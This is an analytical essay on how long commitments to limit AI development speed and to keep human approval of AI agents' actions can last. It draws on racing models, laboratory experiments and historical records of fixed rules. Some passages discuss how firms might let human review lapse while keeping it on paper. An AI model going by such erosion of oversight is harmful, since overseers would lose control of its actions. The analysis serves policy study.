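A lone promise does much less in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three labs racing toward an AI that outperforms the best human experts. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Under a common rule binding all three labs, an extra month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for the wait. A racing lab demands a reduction of 8.3 points before it will accept the same delay. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 because it wants the prize.

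In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs finish development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule would extend development to 69 months and lower that chance to 6 percent. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves. The lab also could not be expected to keep such a pledge voluntarily, because it would gain by speeding up again.

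These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. The share is 91 percent if Gan removes the contest first and 39 percent if he removes it after making each lab count all the danger it adds, for an average of 65 percent. In a scenario that starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent.

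The difference between the models comes from how each treats the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the leading firm's progress creates danger, so if one firm stops, the other can end the danger on its own. In Gan's model, every lab adds danger, and a rival's extra speed adds the same amount whether or not another lab has slowed down. Rivals respond to a slowdown only because it changes their odds of winning the prize. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less.

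Even when firms share the harm, restraint spreads only if one firm holding back makes it more worthwhile for its rivals to do the same.

Gan also finds that labs compensate for safety measures. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. He applies this finding to the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. A firm that keeps human approval for a few named actions could likewise try to recover the lost time by cutting testing or by automating actions just outside the list.

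### When two firms hold back without a government

Two firms may be able to restrain each other without outside enforcement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Firms run no risk if they stay level with it, but getting ahead of it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

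In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows by 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrinks by 1 for each unit of its rival's, in proportional terms. If both firms slow from top speed to the safe pace, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 per period, because its own slower progress costs it 1 and its rival's slower progress gives back 0.5. A leader that slows down alone gives up the full 1. The risk from racing reduces the firms' expected profits as much as a disaster rate of 0.9 per period would. Because 0.9 is more than 0.5 but less than 1, slowing down is worth it only if both firms do it.

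When the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Below 0.5, they cannot sustain restraint, because they would lose more than they gain even if both held back. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In the middle range, a severe conditional commitment sustains restraint. Both firms hold back until one departs from the safe pace, and then both race forever.

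Restraint therefore depends on the firms having enough to lose. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits. If a disaster would do vast harm to the public but little to the firms, the firms could still prefer to race even when the disaster rate relevant to society was well above the threshold.

### What rivals can see

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Firms often use a model internally before they release it, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also considers a fixed delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm that secretly speeds up during the delay gains a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. If the danger is high enough, firms hold back however long the delay is, and if it is low enough, they race even with no delay. In between, they hold back only if the delay is short. When applied to the example above with a constant disaster rate, Fudenberg and Koh's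 formula gives a maximum delay about a third as long at a rate of 0.7 as at 0.9. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a race can go on forever if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and if that takes too long, neither firm wants to stop first. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks the other is likely to be a "crazy type" that would never stop. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make firms less willing to stop, because each can safely wait for the other to do so first. Very fast monitoring restores the incentive to stop. These results assume that firms calculate correctly, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race.

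Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the logic of the two-firm game to two countries that might agree to pause frontier AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and successfully, and 1 if both race. The formula above gives a required detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. At that level, 68 percent of secret advances would still succeed. Inspections that weak can deter a country that compares average payoffs, but they are a poor safeguard if a single breach would be catastrophic.

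Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have less time to discover a breach while a response is still useful, so the countries need more inspections. In Gan's example, the cost of inspections exceeds the gains from cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the price of inspections extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves. More generally, an agreement can become harder to keep even if both sides comply and the gap between them does not narrow.

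### Penalties only for those who sign

The conditional commitments above rely on retaliation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add a penalty that applies only to developers who have agreed to it. In each round of the race they model, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them risks losing everything in a setback, while its rival loses nothing.

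In the model, if skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Below 33 percent, developers do better as a group by skipping precautions, because the gain from speed outweighs the risk. Above 78 percent, caution spreads without any enforcement, because developers copy whoever does best. Between 33 and 78 percent, the group would do better with precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.

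A regulator that punished everyone who skipped precautions would help in the middle range but would also suppress useful risk-taking when the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let two developers agree in advance to take precautions, with the agreement taking effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses can skip precautions without penalty. If a developer signs and then skips them, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Developers willing to sign take precautions only when the other signs too. This produces more safe behavior in the middle range than punishment alone does, and it spares developers that openly take risks.

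The model assumes that a partner can tell when a signer has cheated. It also lets developers choose whether to sign, and these developers ignore harm to anyone outside the race. Freedom to refuse is attractive when nobody knows whether a precaution is worthwhile, but much less so for an action such as a military strike, whose victims had no say in the agreement.

### Promising a limit and a deadline

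A firm might hope to avoid the conflict with its rivals by promising both to respect a limit and to keep up with them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that promises never to exceed a certain monthly risk of catastrophe and never to fall more than 12 months behind the schedule it would follow at full speed. The model uses this deadline in place of a rival.

Whether the lab can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety work. The lab would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the danger enough, even if it put all its computing power into that work. It has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the lab would have to break one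 of the promises, however sincere it was. It might have to break one even above that level, because it also needs computing power for development.

A firm that promises hospitals both human approval and an answer within a minute takes a similar gamble on how fast its reviewers can work. If requests grow faster than the number of reviewers, the firm can still meet the deadline by letting reviewers approve requests without reading them. Customers notice a missed deadline sooner than a careless approval, so the firm is more likely to break its promise of human approval than its promise of speed.

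### From racing to human approval

These models mostly concern the speed of development, while human approval adds a cost to each action. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing a technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops development can still earn money from what it has already built. But a firm that keeps human approval has to pay reviewers for as long as its agents work, and its competitors can offer a lower price on every contract. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI labs' voluntary commitments in general are under constant pressure because rivals can undercut a lab that spends on safety.

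In other ways, human approval should be easier to protect. A firm that secretly drops it saves money every month but usually gains no permanent lead, so a rival that finds out late can still respond. Most markets for AI agents also have no finish line with one large prize, the feature that causes much of the racing in Gan's model. Without a known final round, firms have a continuing reason to protect an arrangement that benefits them.

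Competing firms may also escape most of the harm. If an agent wrongly deletes a hospital's records, the damage falls on the hospital, its patients and perhaps the firm that sold the agent. This resembles the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where only the developer that ignored safety suffers the setback. One firm's restraint then doesn't change how dangerous its rival's agents are, so the rival has no reason to copy that restraint out of fear.

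The share of the harm that the rival has to pay for matters more. In the two-firm game, B would keep approval as long as A does, even without a threat from A, if dropping it carried an expected loss of more than 2 from lawsuits and departing customers. If patients bear most of the harm and can't get compensation, B is still tempted to drop approval. Nuclear launch decisions are closer to the race models, because a mistaken launch could destroy both countries. Each would benefit from the other's restraint, but neither can easily inspect the other's command software.

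Secrecy is a greater problem for rules requiring human approval than for limits on development, because a company eventually reveals a stronger model by releasing it, while lax review can stay hidden. In the earlier game with profits of 6, 8 and 3, suppose A is certain to notice if B deletes the approval rule from its published policy but has only a 10 percent chance of noticing if B's reviewers stop reading what they approve. B would earn 3 by deleting the rule, 6 by honoring it and an expected 7.5 by keeping the text while letting review lapse. A conditional commitment that relies on published policies can therefore keep the rule in writing while encouraging companies to stop following it.

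The race models apply most directly to AI developers that use agents in their own research. In Gan's models, AI systems speed up the work that produces their successors, so a developer that made its research agents wait for human approval would fall behind in the race itself. Its rivals could not see whether the agents were waiting, and a serious failure might harm people other than the developer's customers.

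## Laboratory experiments on promises and safety under competition

The models of rivalry assume that people work out their best move and then make it. Experimenters can check this by paying volunteers to play similar games. Because they control the rules, they can also test whether changing a rule changes behavior.

### A race for a two-pound prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran online between June 2024 and July 2025. Two players each run a company in a technology race. Each round, both players choose between safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps. Each earns 1 point if both choose safe and 2 points if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the safe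 player 0.6. The race lasts nine rounds on average, but players don't know when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe.

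Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analyzed the choices that 338 of them made from the second round onward. The expected earnings below follow from the game's rules.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Expected points each if both always choose unsafe | Expected points each if both always choose safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 | 59 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 | 59 |
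| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 | 59 |

Players chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when two players who always chose it could expect to earn about a ninth of what two safe players would. One reason may be that a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach 90 percent, a player who chooses unsafe once against a rival who never does will win with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Most sellers of AI agents have no such prize to win, so they have less reason to compromise safety for a slight lead.

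The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found almost no difference. Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, was −0.03, and by convention 0.2 is small. Players' scores on a separate test of general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10 percent version, which the experimenters added later, produced more unsafe choices, with a d of 0.34 against the 60 percent version and 0.32 against the 90 percent version. But they ran the versions on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version, and the difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other traits.

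The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. That would raise a 45 percent chance to about 65 percent. Many players behaved as if they had made a conditional commitment, which suggests that one unsafe choice can lead to more. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so this association may not be the effect of the rival's last move alone.

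The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely than those behind to choose unsafe again. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the link with falling behind needs a new test.

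Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from rivalry. Measuring that would require a comparison group in which each player developed the technology alone.

### Competition and harm to other people

An unsafe choice in the race could set back only the player who made it, whereas a firm that drops human approval puts patients or bystanders at risk. Experiments on competition and morals are closer to the firm's situation. In a well-known experiment by Falk and Szech, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Later experiments with other designs cast doubt on how general this result is.

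For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design online tests of whether competition affects moral behavior. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each. In the competitive version, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, which gave them more reason to lie. In another design, people did a dull task, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

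When Huber and colleagues analyzed every design in the same way, they found that competition made moral behavior slightly worse on average, with a pooled effect size (d) of about −0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to −0.03). If moral behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

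Results varied across the designs by more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. Someone who ran only one of the 45 designs could expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31, so a single experiment, even a well-run one, provides little evidence on this question.

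In 26 of the 45 designs, moral behavior affected a person's chance of winning. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect of competition between these designs and the other 19, but they had too few designs to rule one out. Competition could still do more damage where misbehaving helps a person win, as it would for a firm that saves money by skipping review.

*Do markets erode social responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment with a product market. Firms could make a product cheaply and harm people outside the market, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently avoided the harm, and the responsible product sold at a higher price. Responsible behavior generally continued when the experimenters added competing sellers or gave consumers less information. The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas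 of replications lists one successful replication, from 2019.

Consumers in the market still showed less concern for others than people making a similar choice alone. The difference was much smaller in Switzerland than in China. Harmful production was also more common in China, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed equal concern for others when choosing outside the market.

Both projects suggest that competition slightly weakens moral restraint on average and that the setting matters a great deal. Neither supports the view that competition by itself soon destroys that restraint. But Bartling and colleagues also found that responsible behavior responded to costs and prices, as it would if consumers treated it as another feature worth paying for. If customers treated human approval the same way, fewer would pay for it as it became more expensive relative to automation.

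### Rulers who can and cannot bind themselves

*Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, 1995) tests commitment in a game with the same structure as the flood-plain example. A peasant decides how many beans to eat and how many to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. If the dictator sets the tax after the harvest, a peasant who expects to lose most of it will eat the beans instead, and both end up poorer. If the dictator has to fix the tax before planting, the peasant can plant safely. In the experiment, the players together got significantly more of what the game could yield when the dictator could commit.

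*Noisy commitments* reports an experiment with a variant of this game. Accurate commitments again raised efficiency, but unreliable ones lowered it. Theory had predicted that reliability would make no difference.

In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) tested Barro and Gordon's inflation model with 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh. One student in each group of five played the central banker and the other four forecast inflation, although the instructions described the task only as moving water between containers. The banker did best with inflation of 40 but could also gain by pushing it above the forecasts. In one version, the forecasters saw the banker's choice before making their forecasts, so the banker could not surprise them. In the basic version without commitment, the banker saw the average forecast before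 choosing.

Each group played together for several rounds, with a five-in-six chance of continuing after each. In theory, that was enough for the banker's reputation to keep inflation at 40, while a banker who cared only about the current round would have produced an average of 80. In practice, inflation averaged 45 when the banker was bound and 75 when the banker was free. The other versions without commitment added announcements, more openness or a committee.

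| What the banker could do | Average inflation | Banker's payoff in early rounds, as a share of the best possible | Banker's payoff in late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose first and stick to it | 45 | 87% | 92% |
| Choose after the forecasts | 75 | 65% | 64% |
| Announce a plan, then choose freely | 69 | 91% | 73% |
| Choose freely, with the choice revealed afterward | 79 | 70% | 61% |
| Announce a plan and have the choice revealed | 78 | 71% | 63% |
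| Decide freely in a committee of three | 67 | 78% | 84% |

Announcements worked for a while because forecasters partly believed them. Bankers then created more inflation than they had announced, and the benefit faded as forecasters learned from experience. An AI company that publishes a limit it can drop at will may likewise enjoy more trust in the first years than the promise deserves. Showing forecasters the banker's exact choice after each round did not help either, perhaps because they already saw the resulting inflation. Transparency might help more with a promise to require human approval, because compliance is harder to observe than inflation.

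The committees, made up of other students in California, did somewhat better than single bankers but worse than bankers who could bind themselves. Only one of the eight came close to the ideal.

Unemployment also varied more under free bankers than under bound ones, although the freedom to respond to economic shocks should have made it steadier. This was partly because free bankers responded too weakly and partly because each new banker brought a new strategy. Duffy and Heinemann do not treat this as a general rule, since the committees, whose members stayed the same throughout, kept unemployment steadier than the bound bankers did.

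An earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent was more encouraging. In three quarters of their sessions, the players reached the ideal outcome without any commitment, though some later slid back. Duffy and Heinemann suggest that the order of moves explains the difference. Arifovic and Sargent's central banker had to act without seeing the forecasts and so could not deliberately exploit them. If Duffy and Heinemann are right, a notice period like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed could bring some of the benefit of a binding commitment.

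### Promises that nobody enforces

People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether they do so because they have given their word or because they don't want to disappoint someone who expects them to keep it. Ismayilov reports that people were no more generous toward a partner when someone else's promise had raised that partner's expectations. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, although other researchers dispute this.

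If Vanberg is right, a limit on AI autonomy may weaken after a change of leadership. The executive who promised it may feel bound by it, but a successor inherits the customers' expectations without having made the promise.

A one-sided commitment can also backfire in theory. *To Commit or not to Commit?* tests a model in which two parties negotiate over a shared project without knowing each other's costs. In the model, they are less likely to agree if one commits in advance. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant once the experimenters accounted for players who cared about more than their own earnings.

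### From volunteers to organizations

Laboratory evidence is strongest on cause and effect. Outside the laboratory, governments often adopt binding rules because they have already lost control of expectations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the crisis. Duffy and Heinemann avoided this problem by imposing commitment on some groups and not on others. But they made the commitment perfect by fixing the order of moves, so the participants playing bankers could not break a promise. Their results therefore show the value of a binding commitment without showing how a company could make one.

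The stakes were also tiny. Students in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment earned about $37.50 on average for a session of two to three hours, while an AI company might save millions by dropping human approval. Larger savings would increase the temptation to do so, but a company also has more to lose if customers leave.

These games also did not last long enough to test a permanent promise. A central banker in the inflation game typically served for about six rounds, and keeping a promise did not become steadily more expensive. An experimenter could raise the cost of keeping a promise every round and see when players broke it, which would test the theory's prediction that a fixed penalty only delays the breach.

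Most players decided alone, and even the committees had no shareholders, boards or regulators above them. Shareholders might replace a manager who kept a costly promise, while a regulator might punish one who broke it, so organizations could be more or less likely than the volunteers to keep their promises. The games also had no reviewers who might tire of approving an agent's requests. A study of 1,053 testers who answered permission prompts comes closer to that problem.

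## Statistics on how long fixed rules last outside AI

Laboratory games are too short to test a permanent promise, but governments and firms have had fixed rules for decades, and researchers have counted how often they kept them. Most of these rules restrain an organization that could gain by breaking them, though none restricts a machine.

### Fixed exchange rates

A government that pegs its currency promises to keep its value nearly constant against another currency, such as the dollar. Obstfeld and Rogoff (1995), in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, argued that few such promises last. Apart from some very small or oil-rich states, they found only a handful of countries that had kept a tight peg for five years or more. Industrial countries had enough reserves to defeat almost any attack by speculators, but defending a peg that markets doubted could badly hurt the rest of the economy.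 Britain and Sweden gave up their pegs in 1992.

Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, made a larger count of currency pegs, covering 125 countries from 1973 to 2004. They classified a currency as pegged if its month-end rate stayed within 2 percent of a central value for a full calendar year. Of the 398 unbroken pegs they found, 44 percent lasted only one year, and about 30 percent reached five years. The median duration was 2 years and the mean was 4.67. A peg that had lasted three years had a better than 85 percent chance of lasting another year.

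The same data look more encouraging when counted by year. Of the countries with a peg in any given year, 55 percent kept it without a break for five more years. The two figures differ because long pegs are counted in many years and short ones in few. Suppose one firm keeps a single limit for 20 years while another replaces its limit every two years. Only one of the 11 limits is long-lived, but it makes up half of the limits in force in any year.

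Governments that abandon a currency peg often return to one. Fewer than half of the floating periods in Klein and Shambaugh's data lasted three years. Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, point out that many of these short floats were really devaluations, after which the government fixed the currency again at a lower rate.

Bleaney and Tian also found that pegs have become more durable. From 1980 to 1999, about 15.6 percent of pegs ended each year, either because the government changed the rate or let the currency float. From 2000 to 2016, the figure was 9.2 percent. At those rates, half of all pegs would end within about four years in the earlier period and seven in the later one. All of the improvement came from fewer rate changes, since the yearly chance of a switch to floating stayed near 5 percent.

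They attribute the change mainly to lower inflation. When prices rise faster at home than in the country whose currency serves as the anchor, exporters lose customers and the peg becomes harder to maintain each year. Up to an inflation rate of about 20 percent, each extra percentage point of inflation raised the chance of a change of rate in the following year by about 0.4 percentage points. Openness to foreign capital, which many economists had blamed for the crises of the 1990s, did not make a change more likely. Inflation makes a peg harder to keep in the same way that faster agents make a human approval requirement harder to keep, and pegs lasted longer once inflation fell.

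### Budget rules in the European Union

European Union rules require governments to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP and their debts below 60 percent, or falling toward it. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* scores every member state against these and two other limits, ignoring the many exceptions that the law allows. From 1998 to 2021, governments complied in slightly more than half of all cases. The most heavily indebted countries, where the rules were most needed, complied in only a third of cases.

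Many European governments also set budget rules for themselves. Reuter (2017), in *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, examined 51 of these rules in 20 countries between 1995 and 2015.

| National budget rules | Share of years in which the government complied |
|---|---|
| All 51 rules | 51% |
| Limits on debt | 88% |
| Limits on spending | 45% |
| Limits on deficits | 35% |
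| Rule in the constitution | 53% |
| Rule in ordinary law | 51% |
| Rule in a coalition agreement | 56% |
| Political commitment only | 43% |
| Automatic sanctions or corrections | 61% |
| No response to a breach set in advance | 43% |

Putting a rule in the constitution barely helped. Once Reuter controlled for other features of the rules and countries, higher legal status was associated with lower compliance. He suggests that parties are more willing to keep limits they negotiated themselves than ones they inherited. Automatic sanctions no longer made a clear difference after these controls, perhaps because governments did not apply them consistently.

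Governments tended to comply more often under independent scrutiny. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to comply if someone was responsible for warning them in real time that they were about to break the rule. They also complied more often when an independent body rather than a ministry enforced it. The link with enforcement remained after Reuter controlled for lasting differences between countries, but the link with independent monitoring was no longer statistically significant.

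The EU repeatedly rewrote its fiscal rules because member states kept breaking them. In November 2003, the member states' ministers refused to step up proceedings against Germany and France, and in 2005 the EU changed the rules to make more allowance for recessions. After the financial crisis it tightened them, adding a limit on spending growth and a timetable for reducing debt. In 2012, 22 states signed the Fiscal Compact, which required an automatic correction whenever a budget went off course. Larch, Jankovics and Busse write in *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* that the Compact in effect ceased to exist with the 2024 reform.

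That reform kept the 60 percent debt limit but changed what a country above it has to do, so checking only whether the limit survived would miss the change. By the tracker's definitions, a country with debt of 120 percent of GDP previously had to cut it by a twentieth of the excess each year, or 3 points. Since 2025, a cut of 1 point has been enough, but a country at 65 percent now faces a slightly stricter test.

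EU governments have also made heavy use of an escape clause that lets them exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for defense until 2028. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, counted eighteen states that had activated it, two-thirds of the EU's members. Italy was the nineteenth to apply, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). The EU has since extended the clause to some spending on energy security, although the European Fiscal Board (2026) advised in June that energy measures did not justify looser budgets. The clause still has a ceiling and an end date, and governments are supposed to return to their old limits in 2029. Whether they do will be the main evidence of whether those limits can last.

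Even with this flexibility, the European Commission judged in November 2026 that eight of 17 draft budgets from the euro area were at risk of breaking the rules, six of them materially, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). It judged another eight compliant, and Bulgaria's awaited a revised plan.

Small tolerances can also become targets. After 2011, the EU treated a country as broadly compliant with two of its rules if it missed them by no more than 0.5 percent of GDP. In the following years, the average shortfall among countries that missed those rules moved toward 0.5 percent.

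The rules may have been useful despite a compliance rate of one half because, as Reuter notes, a rule may influence a budget even in years when the government breaks it. A deficit of 3.2 percent is almost as good as one of 3 percent. A ban on fully automating a military strike can't be partly met in this way, so a compliance rate that is tolerable for budget rules would be alarming for such a ban.

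### Constitutions and clauses meant to last forever

Most constitutions, like standing prohibitions, have no end date. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The paper estimates that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years.

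Lists of surviving constitutions overstate how long constitutions last, for the same reason that yearly snapshots overstate how long pegs last. In a set of mostly European countries compiled by the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones, nearly a third of current constitutions predate the Second World War. Worldwide, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, according to The Local, which cited a paper by Ginsburg and Melton. Many of the 900, however, were adopted less than a century ago.

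Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main threat to constitutions. A war or an economic crisis makes constitutional limits more burdensome, and a leader who wants to exceed them can either amend the constitution by its own procedure or discard it. Strong enforcement discourages both, while easy amendment reduces the need to discard the constitution. Their data fit this account, since constitutions lasted longer when they had flexible amendment procedures and when more groups had helped adopt them.

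The finding about amendment is less helpful for a permanent limit on AI autonomy because it concerns how long a whole document survives, and such a limit is a single clause. Easy amendment may keep a company's safety framework alive for decades by letting the company remove any clause that becomes inconvenient.

Some constitutions declare particular clauses unamendable. Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) found such clauses in 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988 and 54 percent of those from 1989 to 2013. These figures don't measure how long the clauses last. An unamendable clause loses its legal force when the whole constitution is replaced. Denmark's King's Law of 1665, the charter of an absolute monarchy, declared itself valid "for everlasting time," but in 1849 Denmark adopted a constitution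 that ended absolute rule. Georgia's constitution of 1777 made yearly elections to its assembly "an unalterable rule," but the state replaced the whole document 12 years later.

Norway's constitution has combined the two approaches since 1814. Parliament can amend it fairly easily, but only after an intervening election, and no amendment may contradict its basic principles. Ginsburg and Melton credit the easy amendment for how long the constitution has lasted. A firm could copy the design by protecting a few prohibitions and leaving the rest of its policy open to change, although a single old constitution is weak evidence that this works.

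### Voluntary promises by firms

The corporate record is shorter but closer to the situation of an AI company that sets its own limits. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Eighty-eight firms, or about 9 percent, missed their targets. Another 320, or 31 percent, dropped the target from their reports without disclosing an outcome. The remaining three in five met their targets, perhaps partly because the pandemic reduced many firms' activity in the final year.

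Firms that missed their targets suffered no significant loss in share price, press coverage or environmental ratings, even though announcing the targets had improved their coverage and ratings. A firm could therefore get much of the benefit of a promise years before anyone checked whether the firm had kept it. In Barro and Gordon's terms, the reputational penalty for missing a target was close to zero.

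The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, a joint pledge by firms, had a similar weakness. American chemical companies launched it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Members pledged to follow common codes on safety and pollution, but at first the program had no outside inspectors or explicit penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. Joining an industry pledge may likewise reveal little about how an AI company behaves.

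### How selection distorts the record

Governments and firms may choose to adopt rules they expect to keep. A country with low debt gives up little by adopting a debt limit. Nine of the 11 debt limits in Reuter's sample belonged to formerly communist countries, many of which had low debts, and this probably explains part of the 88 percent compliance rate. For years, the limits may not have restrained any government. A company's ban on letting its AI agents launch weapons would look just as durable if no army wanted to buy those agents.

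A compliance rate can also be high because governments suspend rules before breaking them. Britain limited its net public debt to 40 percent of GDP in 1997 and abandoned the limit in 2008, when the financial crisis was about to push debt far above it. Reuter counts only years in which a rule was in force, so the years after 2008 do not lower the limit's compliance rate.

Selection may explain why old pegs seem safer than new ones. Suppose half of all pegs belong to governments with a 40 percent chance of breaking them each year, and half to governments with a 5 percent chance. In the first year, 22.5 percent of pegs break. After three years, most of the unreliable governments have dropped out and the yearly rate falls to about 12 percent, although no government has become more reliable. Bleaney and Tian's results fit this explanation. In their simpler estimates, each additional year of a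 fixed rate reduced the chance of a change by 1.3 percentage points, but the effect disappeared when they compared each country only with itself. A limit that an AI company has kept for ten years may therefore suggest that the company is reliable, without having become harder to drop.

The same caution applies to rule design. Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues (2023) found that countries that followed well-designed national rules also tended to comply with the EU's rules (*Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?*). Good design may have caused the compliance, or disciplined governments may both design good rules and comply with the EU's. Reuter argues that because voters' preferences change slowly, comparing rules within a country removes much of this problem. Some of it remains, since a government that becomes serious about its budget may appoint an independent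 watchdog and cut spending in the same year.

Selection can also make rules look weaker than they are. King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations. Suteu (2017) writes that unamendable clauses appeal strongly to countries emerging from conflict or dictatorship. These countries have more reason than most to fear that a later government will overturn the constitution. If drafters use the strongest protection where the danger is greatest, a short average life would not prove that the protection had failed.

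### What the lasting rules have in common

Among the features that might make a rule last, a low ongoing burden has the best statistical support. Bleaney and Tian found that currency pegs were more likely to break when inflation was higher, as theory predicts, even when they compared each country with itself over time. This suggests that a rule requiring human approval will be harder to sustain, because human approval is likely to become more expensive relative to automation.

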